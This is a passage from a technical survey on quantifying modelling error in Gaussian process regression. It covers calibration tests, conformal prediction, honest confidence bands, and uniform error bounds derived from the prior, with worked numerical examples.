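However, this error is relative to the group's average, and the two papers use "bias" differently here. Jiménez and colleagues define bias at a single input, as the distance between the average prediction and the true probability. Hoarau averages the true probability over all inputs that get the same predictions, so individual errors can cancel. Suppose both members predict 0.7 for every input in a group, but the true probability is 1 for half the inputs and 0.4 for the other half. The group contains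 70% positives, so the model passes the test, although it is wrong by 0.3 at every input. A model that predicts the overall share of positives for every input, with zero spread, would also pass.

The theorem is also narrower than its name suggests, because it concerns the outcome y and not the size of the error. For example, the ensemble of two is epistemically calibrated if the inputs where its members predict 0.5 and 0.9 have a true probability of 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, and the inputs where both members predict 0.7 have a true probability of exactly 0.7. Yet its spread correctly separates the inputs where the mean is off by 0.2 from those where it is exact.

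Hoarau says that users can trust such models "locally", meaning within a group of inputs with similar predictions, though those inputs may lie far apart. Hoarau tests for epistemic calibration by clustering test inputs by their member predictions and comparing the squared error with the reported variance in each cluster. Bayesian logistic regression, which separates classes with a straight boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data for which a straight boundary is correct. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it was the second worst of the methods the theory covers. Calibration therefore depends on how well the model suits the data, and checking it requires labelled examples the model has not seen.

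### Measuring the total error

Can held-out data, meaning observations that played no part in fitting the model, reveal the modelling error directly? On average, yes. A held-out residual is y − μ(x) = e(x) + ε, and so over many held-out points

average of (y − μ(x))² ≈ average of e(x)² + noise variance.

The noise variance may be known from the instrument or estimated from repeated measurements at the same input. If the mean squared residual is 0.05 and the noise variance is 0.01, the model's root-mean-square error is √(0.05 − 0.01) = 0.2. This error includes bias from any source.

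Intervals can also be tested on held-out data by counting how many observations they contain. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes a calibration plot for regression that repeats the count for several confidence levels. A reliable estimate of coverage needs a fair number of points. With 200 points, intervals whose true coverage is 95% will typically contain between 92% and 98% of them.

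*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) explains why coverage must be measured over many inputs when f is fixed and the measurements are exact. At a single input away from the data, the model gives every possible value a positive probability density, so no one value of f(x) can refute it. At a training input, the interval has zero width and contains the observed value, so coverage is 100% for any kernel and can't test the model. Fresh data can test the share of all inputs at which the interval contains f. Each repetition then draws a new input while f and the training data stay the same, whereas f varies in the Bayesian setting and only the noise varies in the frequentist one.

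In *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (2024), Pion and Vazquez ran such a test on a standard two-dimensional function, using 150 measurements to fit the model and 1,500 fresh inputs to check it. They tried many random settings of the kernel's amplitude and length scales, and none gave the right coverage at every confidence level. The usual likelihood fit gave accurate predictions but poorly calibrated intervals.

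### Training a second model to predict the error

An average error does not show where the model is wrong. One response is to learn the error as a function of x. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, proceed as follows:

1. Train the main model.
2. Compute its squared residual at each held-out input.
3. Train a second model to predict the squared residual from x.
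4. Subtract an estimate of the noise variance.

The expected squared residual at x is v(x) + e(x)², so subtracting v(x) from the squared residual gives an estimate of e(x)², including the part due to bias.

Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP) gives an example of a Gaussian process with data on both sides of a gap. In the gap, the true function goes well outside the one-standard-deviation band. Refitting the process with five extra points from the gap reduces its standard deviation almost to zero everywhere, even though the earlier standard deviation was far too small at those points. DEUP instead keeps the first fit and uses its errors at the five points to learn how its variance relates to its squared error. This gives much more realistic uncertainty estimates in the gap.

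When data arrive one at a time, each new measurement tests the model that existed before it. Lahlou and colleagues train a second model on the errors from these tests to predict the main model's error, so they need no separate held-out set. They found that x alone was not enough to predict this error because the main model keeps changing, so they added inputs such as the density of training data near x and the main model's own variance.

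The second model can also be wrong, especially where held-out errors are scarce. Its training targets are very noisy, because the square of a normally distributed residual has a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean. Estimating the mean square near x to within 10% therefore takes about 200 measurements there, and those measurements could be used to predict f directly. The approach works best when the error follows a simple pattern that carries over from one region to another.

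In a later method from 2023, which Pion and Vazquez describe, Capone and colleagues also train a second model for the interval widths. They keep one Gaussian process for the mean and tune the parameters of another on held-out data until the intervals have the right coverage.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns held-out errors into intervals with guaranteed coverage, whatever the model. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, the steps for a Gaussian process and an allowed miss rate δ are:

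1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of m points.
2. Fit the Gaussian process, including its kernel parameters, to the training set only.
3. For each calibration point, compute the score |yᵢ − μ(xᵢ)|/σ(xᵢ).
4. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − δ)(m + 1) rounded up.
5. At a new input x, use the interval μ(x) ± qσ(x).

With 99 calibration points and δ = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. If q is 3.1 and a correct model would give about 1.96, the reported standard deviations were too small by a factor of about 1.6.

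The guarantee requires the calibration points and the new point to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The score of the new point is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 possible ranks. The interval contains the new observation whenever this score is among the lowest k, which happens with probability at least k/(m + 1), and this is at least 1 − δ. The argument does not depend on the kernel, the prior or the smoothness of f. If there are no ties, the coverage is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(m + 1), so the intervals are not much wider than this coverage requires. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) uses these intervals for models in chemistry, where it describes some misspecification as nearly certain.

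The calibration points cannot also help to fit the model. At the 95% level there must be at least 19 of them, because with fewer, k exceeds m and the interval is infinite. If each measurement is an expensive simulation, setting points aside is a real cost. Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, avoid it by leaving out one point at a time. For each i, they compute the mean μ₋ᵢ and standard deviation σ₋ᵢ without point i, and from these the score

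Rᵢ = |yᵢ − μ₋ᵢ(xᵢ)|/σ₋ᵢ(xᵢ).

At a new input x, this gives n upper limits μ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢσ₋ᵢ(x). The method, called J+GP, takes the k-th smallest as the upper end of the interval, with k computed as before but with n in place of m, and finds the lower end in the same way. Reusing the data weakens the coverage guarantee to 1 − 2δ, so a nominal 95% interval is guaranteed only 90% coverage. A min-max version builds the interval outwards from the highest and lowest leave-one-out predictions, which restores the 1 − δ guarantee but makes the interval wider.

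Jaber and colleagues tested these methods on a simulator of clogging in the steam generators of nuclear reactors, with 800 runs for fitting and 200 for testing. The table shows nominal 95% intervals for a fairly smooth Matérn kernel. The last column is the rank correlation between interval width and the size of the error.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Correlation of width with error |
|---|---|---|---|
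| Standard Gaussian process interval | 88.5% | 1.94 | 0.28 |
| J+GP | 90.5% | 2.07 | 0.28 |
| Min-max, with scores divided by σ | 96.0% | 2.48 | 0.39 |
| Min-max, with plain residuals as scores | 95.0% | 2.23 | 0.61 |

The Gaussian process explained 99.7% of the variance in the test runs, but its intervals were too narrow. Their width is proportional to σ(x), which only weakly indicated where the errors were large. The min-max intervals that did not use σ(x) followed the errors more closely. Their width varies with the disagreement between the leave-one-out predictions. That disagreement depends on the observed values, whereas σ(x) does not when the kernel parameters are fixed.

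In a 2024 paper, Pion and Vazquez compared several versions on test functions with exact measurements. On the two-dimensional function described above, the standard intervals became overconfident as the assumed kernel became smoother. All the conformal methods improved coverage by widening the intervals. One of them, full conformal prediction, tries candidate values for the new observation and keeps those that would not give an unusually high score. Its intervals were narrower than those from J+GP but had lower coverage. In 2025, Pion and Vazquez extended the approach from intervals at one chosen level to a complete predictive distribution. This distribution is a step function, which many search algorithms cannot use directly, so they also proposed a smooth alternative, obtained by fitting a flexible bell-shaped curve to the leave-one-out residuals.

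### Why conformal coverage is not a bound on f − μ

A conformal interval μ(x) ± qσ(x) has the same form as an error bound with scaling factor β = q, but its coverage is averaged over inputs. That average can be high even if the interval fails at some inputs.

Suppose that the prediction is exact at 96% of inputs and wrong by 1 at the other 4%, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and σ(x) is the same everywhere. With plenty of calibration data, the 95% conformal interval is the prediction ± 0.256. It contains about 99% of new observations at the easy inputs and almost none at the difficult ones, which averages to 95%. More calibration data would not change this. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for misspecified regression models, and one of its examples is a straight line fitted to a sine curve. In the deep-ensemble experiment, only 3% of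 inputs fall in the region with the six oscillations, so a valid 95% conformal interval could miss every observation there. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* notes that conformal methods cannot guarantee coverage at each input without further assumptions.

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, and a user has only one. Jaber and colleagues cite a formula for how much coverage varies between sets. For split conformal prediction with 99 calibration points and a 95% target, it gives a standard deviation in coverage of about 2 percentage points.

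With noisy data, the guarantee covers a new observation y, but a controller needs to know f(x). If the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, then whenever f(x) lies outside the interval, y also lies outside it at least half the time. The probability that f(x) lies outside is therefore at most 2δ, so a 95% interval for y contains f(x) with probability at least 90%. This probability is also an average over inputs.

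None of these guarantees holds if the distribution of inputs changes. If a controller moved the machine in the example into the difficult 4% of inputs, coverage would fall from 95% to almost zero, even though neither the model nor the function had changed. Controllers and safe optimisation algorithms use earlier predictions to choose inputs, so the points they visit are generally not exchangeable with the calibration data. Placing measurements on an even grid, instead of drawing them at random, also breaks exchangeability.

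Xu, Lu and Giannakis (2024), in *Online scalable Gaussian processes with conformal prediction for guaranteed coverage*, adjust the threshold q after each observation in a data stream, depending on whether the interval contained it. This achieves the intended coverage over the long run, but the misses can still all occur together. If a robot makes 20 movements of equal length, and the interval misses every observation in one movement but none in the others, the coverage is still 95%.

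## Why data alone cannot bound the error at every input

Held-out data can estimate the average error, but a controller needs a bound on the error at every input it might reach. A finite data set cannot provide that bound without an assumption about f.

### The scaling argument

Suppose that the measurements are exact, that f passes through all n data points, and that x is an input nobody has measured. Take a function r that is zero at every measured input but not at x, such as the one built earlier for the worked example. For any number c, the function f + cr passes through the same data points as f. The prediction μ(x) is therefore the same too, and the error at x is

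f(x) + cr(x) − μ(x) = e(x) + cr(x).

In the worked example, with f = 0 and r(1) = 0.734, the error at x = 1 is 7.34 for c = 10 and 734 for c = 1,000. A bound computed from the data has the same value in both cases, so the error exceeds it when c is large enough. The argument does not use any property of the Gaussian process, so it applies equally to a neural network.

The argument rests on four premises: the data set is finite, the input x lies outside it (as all but n inputs do), the bound uses only the data, and every function f + cr might be the true one. Only the last premise is open to dispute, so a finite bound requires an assumption about f that rules out large values of c.

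### Why smoothness needs a number

Smoothness alone does not exclude a function that shoots up to 734 between two zeros, even though most engineers would say that their system is smooth and that such a function is absurd. The function 1,000r has as many derivatives as r. Assuming that f belongs to the RKHS does not limit c either, because an RKHS is a linear space, so if it contains r it also contains cr, with norm |c|‖r‖. Assuming that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L|x − x'| for some number L, has the same problem, because multiplying a function by c multiplies its L by |c|.

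A specific limit on ‖f‖ does exclude large multiples. With ‖f‖ ≤ 5 in the worked example, the error at x = 1 is at most 4.28, which the tall function attains. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* that finite bounds typically require such a limit when the function space is infinite-dimensional, as the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel is.

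Some assumptions bound the error without specifying a number. If f has a fixed, finite set of unknown coefficients, enough measurements determine it. For example, two exact measurements fix a straight line, because the only straight line that vanishes at two inputs is zero everywhere. Restricting the shape of f can also be enough. If f never increases, its value between two measured inputs lies between the two measured values, so in the worked example f(1) must be 0. But beyond the outermost measurements, f can still differ from the nearest measured value by any amount. Both assumptions are strong, and exact data that agree with them do not confirm them, because adding r to f would break either one without changing the data.

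### Noise and honest confidence bands

The same problem arises when the measurements are noisy. Since f and f + cr agree at every measured input, their noisy measurements have the same distribution. If an interval contains the true value at x with 95% probability for every c, it must contain both of any two values, however far apart, with probability at least 90%. It is therefore infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

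If the measurements eventually fill the whole range of inputs, the data might reveal how smooth f is, and so how wide the intervals need to be. Statisticians have studied this question through honest confidence bands. Giné and Nickl (2010), in *Confidence bands in density estimation*, call a band honest over a class of functions if its lowest coverage over the class reaches the stated level as the sample grows, so that a single sample size works for every function in the class. Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, uses "dishonest" for a weaker guarantee, under which each function eventually gets the stated coverage but the sample size needed depends on the unknown f.

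Ideally, an honest band would also be adaptive, meaning narrow when f is smooth and wide when it is rough. Some estimators reach the best possible rate of convergence without knowing the smoothness of f, but Low (1997), in *On nonparametric confidence intervals*, proved that confidence intervals cannot adapt in this way. If the only assumption is a limit on derivatives, an interval that keeps its coverage over the whole class cannot shrink at a faster rate than the best fixed-length interval. Low's result was for probability densities, and Genovese and Wasserman extended it to regression in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*.

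Noise can make a rough function look smooth. Suppose we take 1,000 evenly spaced measurements between 0 and 1, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. Compare f = 0 with a function that is zero except for a triangular spike of height 0.053 and slopes of ±10, centred on one of the measured inputs. The spike covers 11 measurements, but its peak is only about half a noise standard deviation high. Even for someone who knows where to look, the best possible test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the spike only 26% of the time when it is present.

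A 95% interval at the location of the peak that is valid for all functions with L up to 10 must contain 0.053 at least 95% of the time when the spike is there. Checking whether the interval excludes 0.053 is therefore a test that wrongly rules out the spike at most 5% of the time. The best such test rules out the spike only 26% of the time when f is zero everywhere, so in that case the interval contains 0.053 in at least 74% of repetitions. It also contains 0 in at least 95% of them, so it contains both values in at least 69%.

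In general, a spike that is this hard to detect has a height of about (1.5Lσ²/n)^(1/3), where L is the steepest slope the user is willing to allow and σ here is the standard deviation of the noise. Allowing slopes eight times as steep doubles this height. Genovese and Wasserman prove a lower limit of the same form for the width of a whole band, with an extra factor of (log n)^(1/3). This limit applies even if the true function is flat.

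*Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2015) shows that when L is known, the best fixed-length interval for the value of f at one input is 95.6% efficient in large samples if f is constant, so any other interval with the same coverage over the class can be at most 4.4% shorter on average. A method that estimates L from the data must therefore either shorten the interval very little or lose coverage for some functions.

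### How the choice of constant appears in practice

Some methods leave the choice of constant implicit. One is undersmoothing, where the user smooths the data less than would give the best prediction, to make the bias negligible. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, show that undersmoothing implies a particular, calculable limit on the derivative at each sample size. They recommend choosing the limit explicitly, from knowledge of the problem.

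The choice of smoothness limit can change a study's conclusion. Armstrong and Kolesár reanalysed data in which US counties that received help in applying for Head Start, a programme for young children, had much lower child mortality. The original intervals ignored smoothing bias. With an explicit limit on the second derivative, the uncertainty was much larger, unless the limit forced the function to be almost a straight line.

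Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, reports that intervals widened by a stated worst-case bias are now standard in several areas of applied economics. The interval is widened by the full stated amount even if the true bias is zero. If the stated worst-case bias is 1, an honest test cannot be guaranteed to detect an effect smaller than 2, even with no sampling error.

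Genovese and Wasserman instead offer a weaker guarantee. Their bands need not contain f, only a simplified version of it without isolated spikes. That may suit a scientist who wants the main features of a curve, but a spike outside the bands could damage a robot.

### Extra conditions that restore adaptation

Giné and Nickl showed that bands can be both honest and adaptive if f is self-similar, which means roughly that it is as rough at fine scales as at coarse ones. Let Kⱼf be a smoothed version of f that blurs details smaller than about 2⁻ʲ. For a function of smoothness t, their condition requires that

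b₁2⁻ʲᵗ ≤ max |Kⱼf − f| ≤ b₂2⁻ʲᵗ

for all sufficiently large j, with fixed positive numbers b₁ and b₂. The upper limit is an ordinary smoothness condition. The lower limit is the new part, and it excludes functions that look smooth at the scales the data can resolve but are rougher below them. The user can then measure how much f changes when smoothed at a coarse scale and extrapolate to finer ones. The polished tail condition of Szabó and colleagues works in a similar way.

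Bull argues that self-similar functions are typical, because almost every function drawn at random in a natural way satisfies a slightly weaker version of the condition for some choice of its constants. Bull also proves that the condition cannot be much weaker than this version if bands are to adapt to every degree of smoothness in a range.

Armstrong (2018), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, writes the lower limit in terms of a number ε, where a smaller ε admits more functions. Armstrong proves that any adaptive band must be wider by a factor proportional to ε^(−1/(2γ+1)), where γ is the smoothness of f. For Lipschitz functions γ = 1, so making ε ten times smaller widens the band by a factor of about 2.2. Armstrong also proves that ε cannot be learned from the data, so the user in effect replaces an assumption about L with one about ε. This may be an improvement,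 because ε has no units and does not change when f is rescaled. Bull suggests that users might set such constants by convention, as they do with the 95% level.

Confidence intervals can also adapt to unknown smoothness when the function's shape is restricted. For decreasing functions, *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) describes intervals whose expected length is within a constant factor of the best possible at every degree of smoothness up to Lipschitz continuity. It notes that adaptive intervals exist for convex functions too.

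### Data can refute a constant but not confirm it

Data do say something about B and L. With exact measurements, every function through the data has a norm of at least

‖μ‖ = √(**y**ᵀK⁻¹**y**),

because the posterior mean is the function of smallest norm that fits. Likewise, L is at least as large as the steepest slope between any two measurements. If the measurements at x = 0 and x = 2 were 0 and 8, the norm would have to be at least 8.0 and L at least 4, so an assumed B of 5 would be wrong.

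No such calculation gives an upper limit. For any f in the RKHS that passes through the data,

‖f‖² = ‖μ‖² + ‖f − μ‖².

The first term on the right comes from the data. The second is the squared norm of a function that is zero at every measured input, so this term can be any size without affecting the data. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the general formulas for the RKHS norm and found that numerical methods based on them can give lower bounds on the norm but not, in general, upper bounds.

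In the worked example both observations are zero, so both lower limits are zero and the data fit every B and every L. Suppose the true function is the tall one of norm 5. A third measurement, at x = 1, would return 4.28 and raise the lower limit on the norm from 0 to 5, which would show that an assumed B = 3 was too small. The steepest observed slope would be 4.28, still below the function's true maximum of about 5.8. A third measurement of 0, however, would not confirm B = 3, because other functions of large norm are zero at all three inputs.

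With noisy data, the lower limits need a correction. If f = 0 and measurements at x = 0 and x = 0.1 return 0.1 and −0.1, the curve through them has a norm of 1.42 and a slope of −2, both due entirely to noise. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, corrects for this by testing each candidate value of L. A value passes if some function whose Lipschitz constant does not exceed that value comes close enough to the measured averages, given the noise. The smallest value that passes is a lower confidence limit, and Keslin proves that it approaches the true L as randomly chosen inputs fill the space. Keslin also suggests lowering the confidence level so that the limit overestimates L more often. However, the confidence level sets only a minimum for how often the limit stays below L, so lowering it does not guarantee how often the limit will exceed L.

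Using a lower limit as if it were the constant itself is risky. *Nonparametric Regression, Confidence Regions and Regularization* (2007) gives an example with noisy data from the function sin(4πt), whose second derivative reaches 157.9. The second derivative of the smoothest function consistent with the data reaches only 117.7. If the user assumes a limit of about 117.7, the upper and lower bounds merge into a single curve, which is not the true function.

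Even thousands of measurements consistent with an assumed L cannot confirm it, because f could still have a steep spike between them. A denser grid forces any unseen spike to be narrower but does not limit its height. To rule out tall, narrow spikes, the user needs another fact about f, such as a limit M on its second derivative. The slope anywhere between two exact measurements a distance d apart then differs from their average slope by at most Md/2, which gives an upper limit on L. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) mentions a motor with a known maximum torque as a case where such a limit is available. That limit comes from physics, though, and measurements of f cannot confirm M any more than they can confirm L. Methods that estimate the norm with a guarantee also need an extra assumption. For example, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues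 (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, assume that the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of simulated functions.

### Why convergence theorems do not supply a bound

Many learning methods are provably consistent, meaning that their predictions converge to f as the data accumulate, but consistency does not bound the error after a given number of measurements. Without further assumptions, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

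Even exact data cannot bound the error at every input. Suppose that at stage m we measure f exactly at every multiple of 2⁻ᵐ between 0 and 1, and that f is made of triangular bumps, with the m-th bump lying between 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ and 2⁻ᵐ. This bump and all later ones fit inside the first gap of the stage-m grid, so the stage-m data are the same whether the bump points up or down. Whatever a method predicts at the bump's peak, one of the two directions makes its error there at least as large as the bump's height. Choosing that direction at every stage gives a single function f for which this holds at every stage.

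If the heights shrink to zero, then f is continuous, and straight lines drawn between neighbouring data points converge to it. But the heights can shrink arbitrarily slowly. With a height of 1/(1 + log₁₀ m), the largest error is still at least 0.50 after 1,025 measurements and 0.43 after about a million.

Confidence intervals that are dishonest in Bull's sense have the same problem. In simulations by Armstrong and Kolesár, several commonly used intervals with the amount of smoothing chosen from the data had coverage far below the stated level.

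Stronger assumptions give a known rate of convergence but not a numerical bound on the error. Fiedler and colleagues note that learning-rate theorems for kernel methods only require f to belong to a suitable RKHS, and the user never needs to know the norm of f. With exact data, the error is at most ‖f‖σ(x), and an engineer can make σ(x) arbitrarily small by measuring densely enough. But without a value for ‖f‖, the engineer cannot tell when the error has fallen below, say, 0.1.

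## Bounds from assuming that the true function is a draw from the prior

A bound on the error needs an assumption that deals with functions such as f + cr for large c. The Bayesian assumption is that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process used as the model's prior, and that the noise is normal with the model's assumed variance λ. This allows every value of c but makes large values improbable enough to count towards a stated failure rate δ. The kernel's parameters are taken as known here, and wrong parameters are a separate problem.

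### The interval at one input

Under these assumptions e(x)/σ(x) is standard normal, as shown earlier, so the pointwise bound |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ 1.96σ(x) holds with 95% probability. In the worked example the bound is 1.68 at x = 1, and the function of norm 5 lies outside it, five standard deviations from the mean.

A formula in δ helps in deriving a uniform bound. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use the inequality P(|Z| > c) ≤ e^(−c²/2) for a standard normal variable Z. Setting the right side to δ gives c = √(2 log(1/δ)). For δ = 0.05 this is 2.45, somewhat more than the exact 1.96, but c grows slowly as δ shrinks and is only 5.26 for a failure rate of one in a million.

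The inequality holds whatever the earlier observations were, so an algorithm can use them to choose its next input without invalidating the bound. Conformal prediction lacks this advantage because it needs exchangeable data. To make the bound hold at every step, Srinivas and colleagues allow a failure rate of 6δ/(π²t²) at step t, and these rates add up to δ. With δ = 0.05, the multiplier of σ(x) at a single input rises from 2.64 at the first step to 5.04 at the hundredth.

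### From a grid to every input

*Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) extends the bound to all inputs in a bounded region. The proof has three steps.

1. Lay a grid over the region so that every input is within a distance τ of some grid point. The smallest number of points that achieves this is the covering number M(τ). For a cube with edge r in d dimensions, it is at most (1 + r√d/(2τ))^d.
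2. Apply the tail inequality at each grid point with a failure rate of δ/M(τ). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). So with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most βσ(x') at every grid point x', where β = √(2 log(M(τ)/δ)).
3. For any other input x, take the nearest grid point x'. Moving from x' to x changes f by at most L_f τ, μ by at most L_μ τ and σ by at most ω_σ(τ).

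Adding up these changes gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) + γ for every x in the region,

β = √(2 log(M(τ)/δ)),  γ = (L_f + L_μ)τ + βω_σ(τ).

(Lederer and colleagues write β for the square of this multiplier.) The grid exists only in the proof, so nobody has to measure or compute anything at its points. Teutsch and colleagues take their grid argument for random noise from this proof.

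L_μ, a Lipschitz constant of the posterior mean, comes from the data and the kernel. If L_k is the steepest slope of the kernel, then moving a distance τ changes each of the n entries of **k**(x) by at most L_k τ, and so

L_μ ≤ L_k √n ‖(K + λI)⁻¹**y**‖,

where the bars denote the ordinary length of a vector.

The 2019 paper gives a formula for ω_σ(τ) that grows with the number of measurements. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2023) improves it to √(2L_k τ), using the fact that σ differs between two inputs by at most the prior standard deviation of the difference between the function's values there. For kernels that depend only on x − x', it gives a limit proportional to τ. In the worked example this limit is 1.41τ, which is 0.0014 at τ = 0.001, compared with 0.072 from the 2019 formula.

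The remaining constant, L_f, bounds the slope of the unknown function. Lederer and colleagues note that, for control systems, a simplified physical model often supplies this bound, and *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* (2025) applies their theorem with such a constant. Strictly speaking, a fixed L_f conflicts with the prior, because a function drawn from the prior has some small probability of exceeding any given slope. It is cleaner to derive L_f from the prior as well and add to δ the probability that the bound fails.

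### A slope limit from the prior

If the kernel is smooth enough (four continuous derivatives suffice), the slope of a draw is itself a Gaussian process, whose kernel is the second derivative ∂²k/∂x∂x'. Limiting the slope of f therefore amounts to limiting the maximum of a Gaussian process. Lederer and colleagues first bound the average maximum, using the number of small balls needed to cover the region. They then use the Borell–TIS inequality, which says that the maximum rarely goes far above its average. With probability at least 1 − δ_L, the slope in the i-th input direction is at most

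Lᵢ = √(2 log(2d/δ_L)) sᵢ + 12√(6d) max{sᵢ, √(rDᵢ)}.

Here sᵢ is the largest prior standard deviation of that slope, Dᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of its kernel, and r is the size of the region. The constant L_f is the length of the vector (L₁, …, L_d).

In the worked example, s is 1.41 and D is 3.90 on the interval from 0 to 2, with δ_L = 0.01. The first term is 4.6 and the second is 82.1, so L_f = 86.7. This is far too large. Rice's formula, which gives the expected number of times a smooth random curve crosses a level, shows that over 99% of draws have slopes below 4.6 throughout the interval. Lederer and colleagues likewise found their constant too large by a factor of 10 to 100 in a simulation.

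They also warn against using the steepest slope of the posterior mean μ in place of L_f, as an earlier method did, because draws are usually steeper than μ. In the worked example, μ is zero everywhere, so that method would give L_f = 0.

The method does not work for every kernel. Draws from the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck kernel, the roughest common Matérn kernel, are almost nowhere differentiable, so they have no Lipschitz constant. Where the method works, the two failure rates have to be added. *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026), which uses the Lipschitz constant from this method when no other slope limit is available, leaves δ_L out of its formulas but notes that every later probability must include it.

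### Choosing the grid width

A finer grid makes γ smaller but β larger. The table shows this effect in the worked example on the interval from 0 to 2. The example uses δ = 0.04 and δ_L = 0.01, for a total failure rate of 5%. The other constants are L_f = 86.7, L_μ = 0 and ω_σ(τ) = 1.41τ.

| Grid width τ | Grid points | β | γ | Bound at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.32 | 9.14 | 11.99 |
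| 0.01 | 100 | 3.96 | 0.92 | 4.31 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 4.34 | 0.19 | 3.91 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 5.43 | 0.0009 | 4.65 |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million | 6.58 | 0.000001 | 5.64 |

The slope term dominates the bound on a coarse grid and is negligible on a very fine one. Refining the grid increases β only moderately, because β grows with the square root of a logarithm. At x = 1 the best width is about 0.002. At x = 0, where σ is zero, the bound equals γ, so the finest grid is best. No single width is best at all inputs, and Lederer and colleagues choose τ small enough to make γ negligible.

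The poor slope constant has little effect on the bound. Replacing 86.7 with 4.6 and choosing τ again lowers the best bound at x = 1 from 3.91 to 3.43.

The union bound widens the result more, because it adds up the failure rates of neighbouring grid points as if they never failed together, although f has almost the same value at both. By Rice's formula, at least 95% of draws stay between −2.52 and 2.52 over the whole interval before any measurement. The grid bound of 3.91 at x = 1 is wider than that even after two perfect measurements. The function of norm 5 lies outside the bound for τ = 0.002 and inside the bound for the finest grid, but only because the finest grid's bound is looser.

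More input dimensions make β larger. In a two-dimensional simulation, Lederer and colleagues used τ = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 0.01 on a 10-by-8 region, for which the covering formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ grid points and β ≈ 9.5. For their simulated robot arm, which has four input dimensions, β is about 13. Srinivas and colleagues tested their search algorithm on functions drawn from the prior, so the assumption was exactly right. The algorithm did better when they divided the square of the theoretical multiplier by five.

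### How fast the bound shrinks with more data

As data accumulate, the limit on L_μ can grow in proportion to n, so τ must shrink faster than 1/n to keep γ small. β then grows roughly like √(log n). The bound therefore goes to zero if σ(x) shrinks faster than 1/√(log n) at every input, which is a mild requirement. *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (2026) avoids the growth of L_μ by limiting the slope of the error f − μ, with constants that depend only on the kernel and the failure rate.

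In their 2021 extension, Lederer and colleagues show how the placement of the data controls σ(x). Suppose that the kernel depends only on distance and decreases with it, and write k(ρ) for its value at distance ρ. If m measurements lie within a distance ρ of x, then

σ²(x) ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)²/(k(0) + λ/m).

The right-hand side is the variance that would remain after m repeated measurements at a single input a distance ρ away. With the worked example's kernel and a noise variance of 0.1, a hundred measurements within 0.1 of x guarantee σ(x) ≤ 0.144. More measurements at that distance would never lower this bound below 0.141, whereas a thousand measurements within 0.01 of x guarantee σ(x) ≤ 0.017. For the bound to shrink to zero, the measurements must therefore get closer to x as well as more numerous. They do not have to surround x, and dense measurements along a line through it are enough.

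For a squared-exponential kernel and inputs drawn uniformly at random from an interval, the best choice of ρ gives a bound on σ(x) that falls like n^(−1/3), so ten times as much data cuts it by a factor of about 2.2. The extension also proves that the largest error over the region converges to zero with probability one when the data are dense enough everywhere. This result does not require knowing L_f, since the prior guarantees that a finite slope limit exists. Unlike the consistency theorems discussed earlier, the approach also gives a numerical bound at each sample size, so an engineer who accepts the prior can compute when it falls below 0.1.

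### Why draws from the prior have no finite norm

It might seem that a draw from the prior would belong to the RKHS of the same kernel, so that a norm bound would cover it for some large enough B. For the usual kernels this is false with probability one. Kanagawa and colleagues explain why by writing both kinds of function as sums of the same basis functions ψ₁, ψ₂, …, which come from the kernel:

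- a draw is F(x) = Z₁ψ₁(x) + Z₂ψ₂(x) + …, where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables;
- a function in the RKHS is g(x) = a₁ψ₁(x) + a₂ψ₂(x) + …, where the sum a₁² + a₂² + … is finite and equals ‖g‖².

Each Zᵢ² has mean 1, so the sum of the first m terms of a draw has an expected squared norm of m, which grows without limit as m increases. Kanagawa and colleagues caution that this is not a proof, because the sum for F converges in a weaker sense than the RKHS norm requires.

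The proof uses Driscoll's zero–one law. If draws are continuous, then for any RKHS that contains the kernel's own, a draw belongs to that RKHS with probability either zero or one. The probability is one exactly when the squared norms of the basis functions ψ₁, ψ₂, …, measured in that RKHS, have a finite sum. In the kernel's own RKHS, each of these norms is 1. If there are infinitely many basis functions, as there are for squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, the sum is infinite and the probability is zero.

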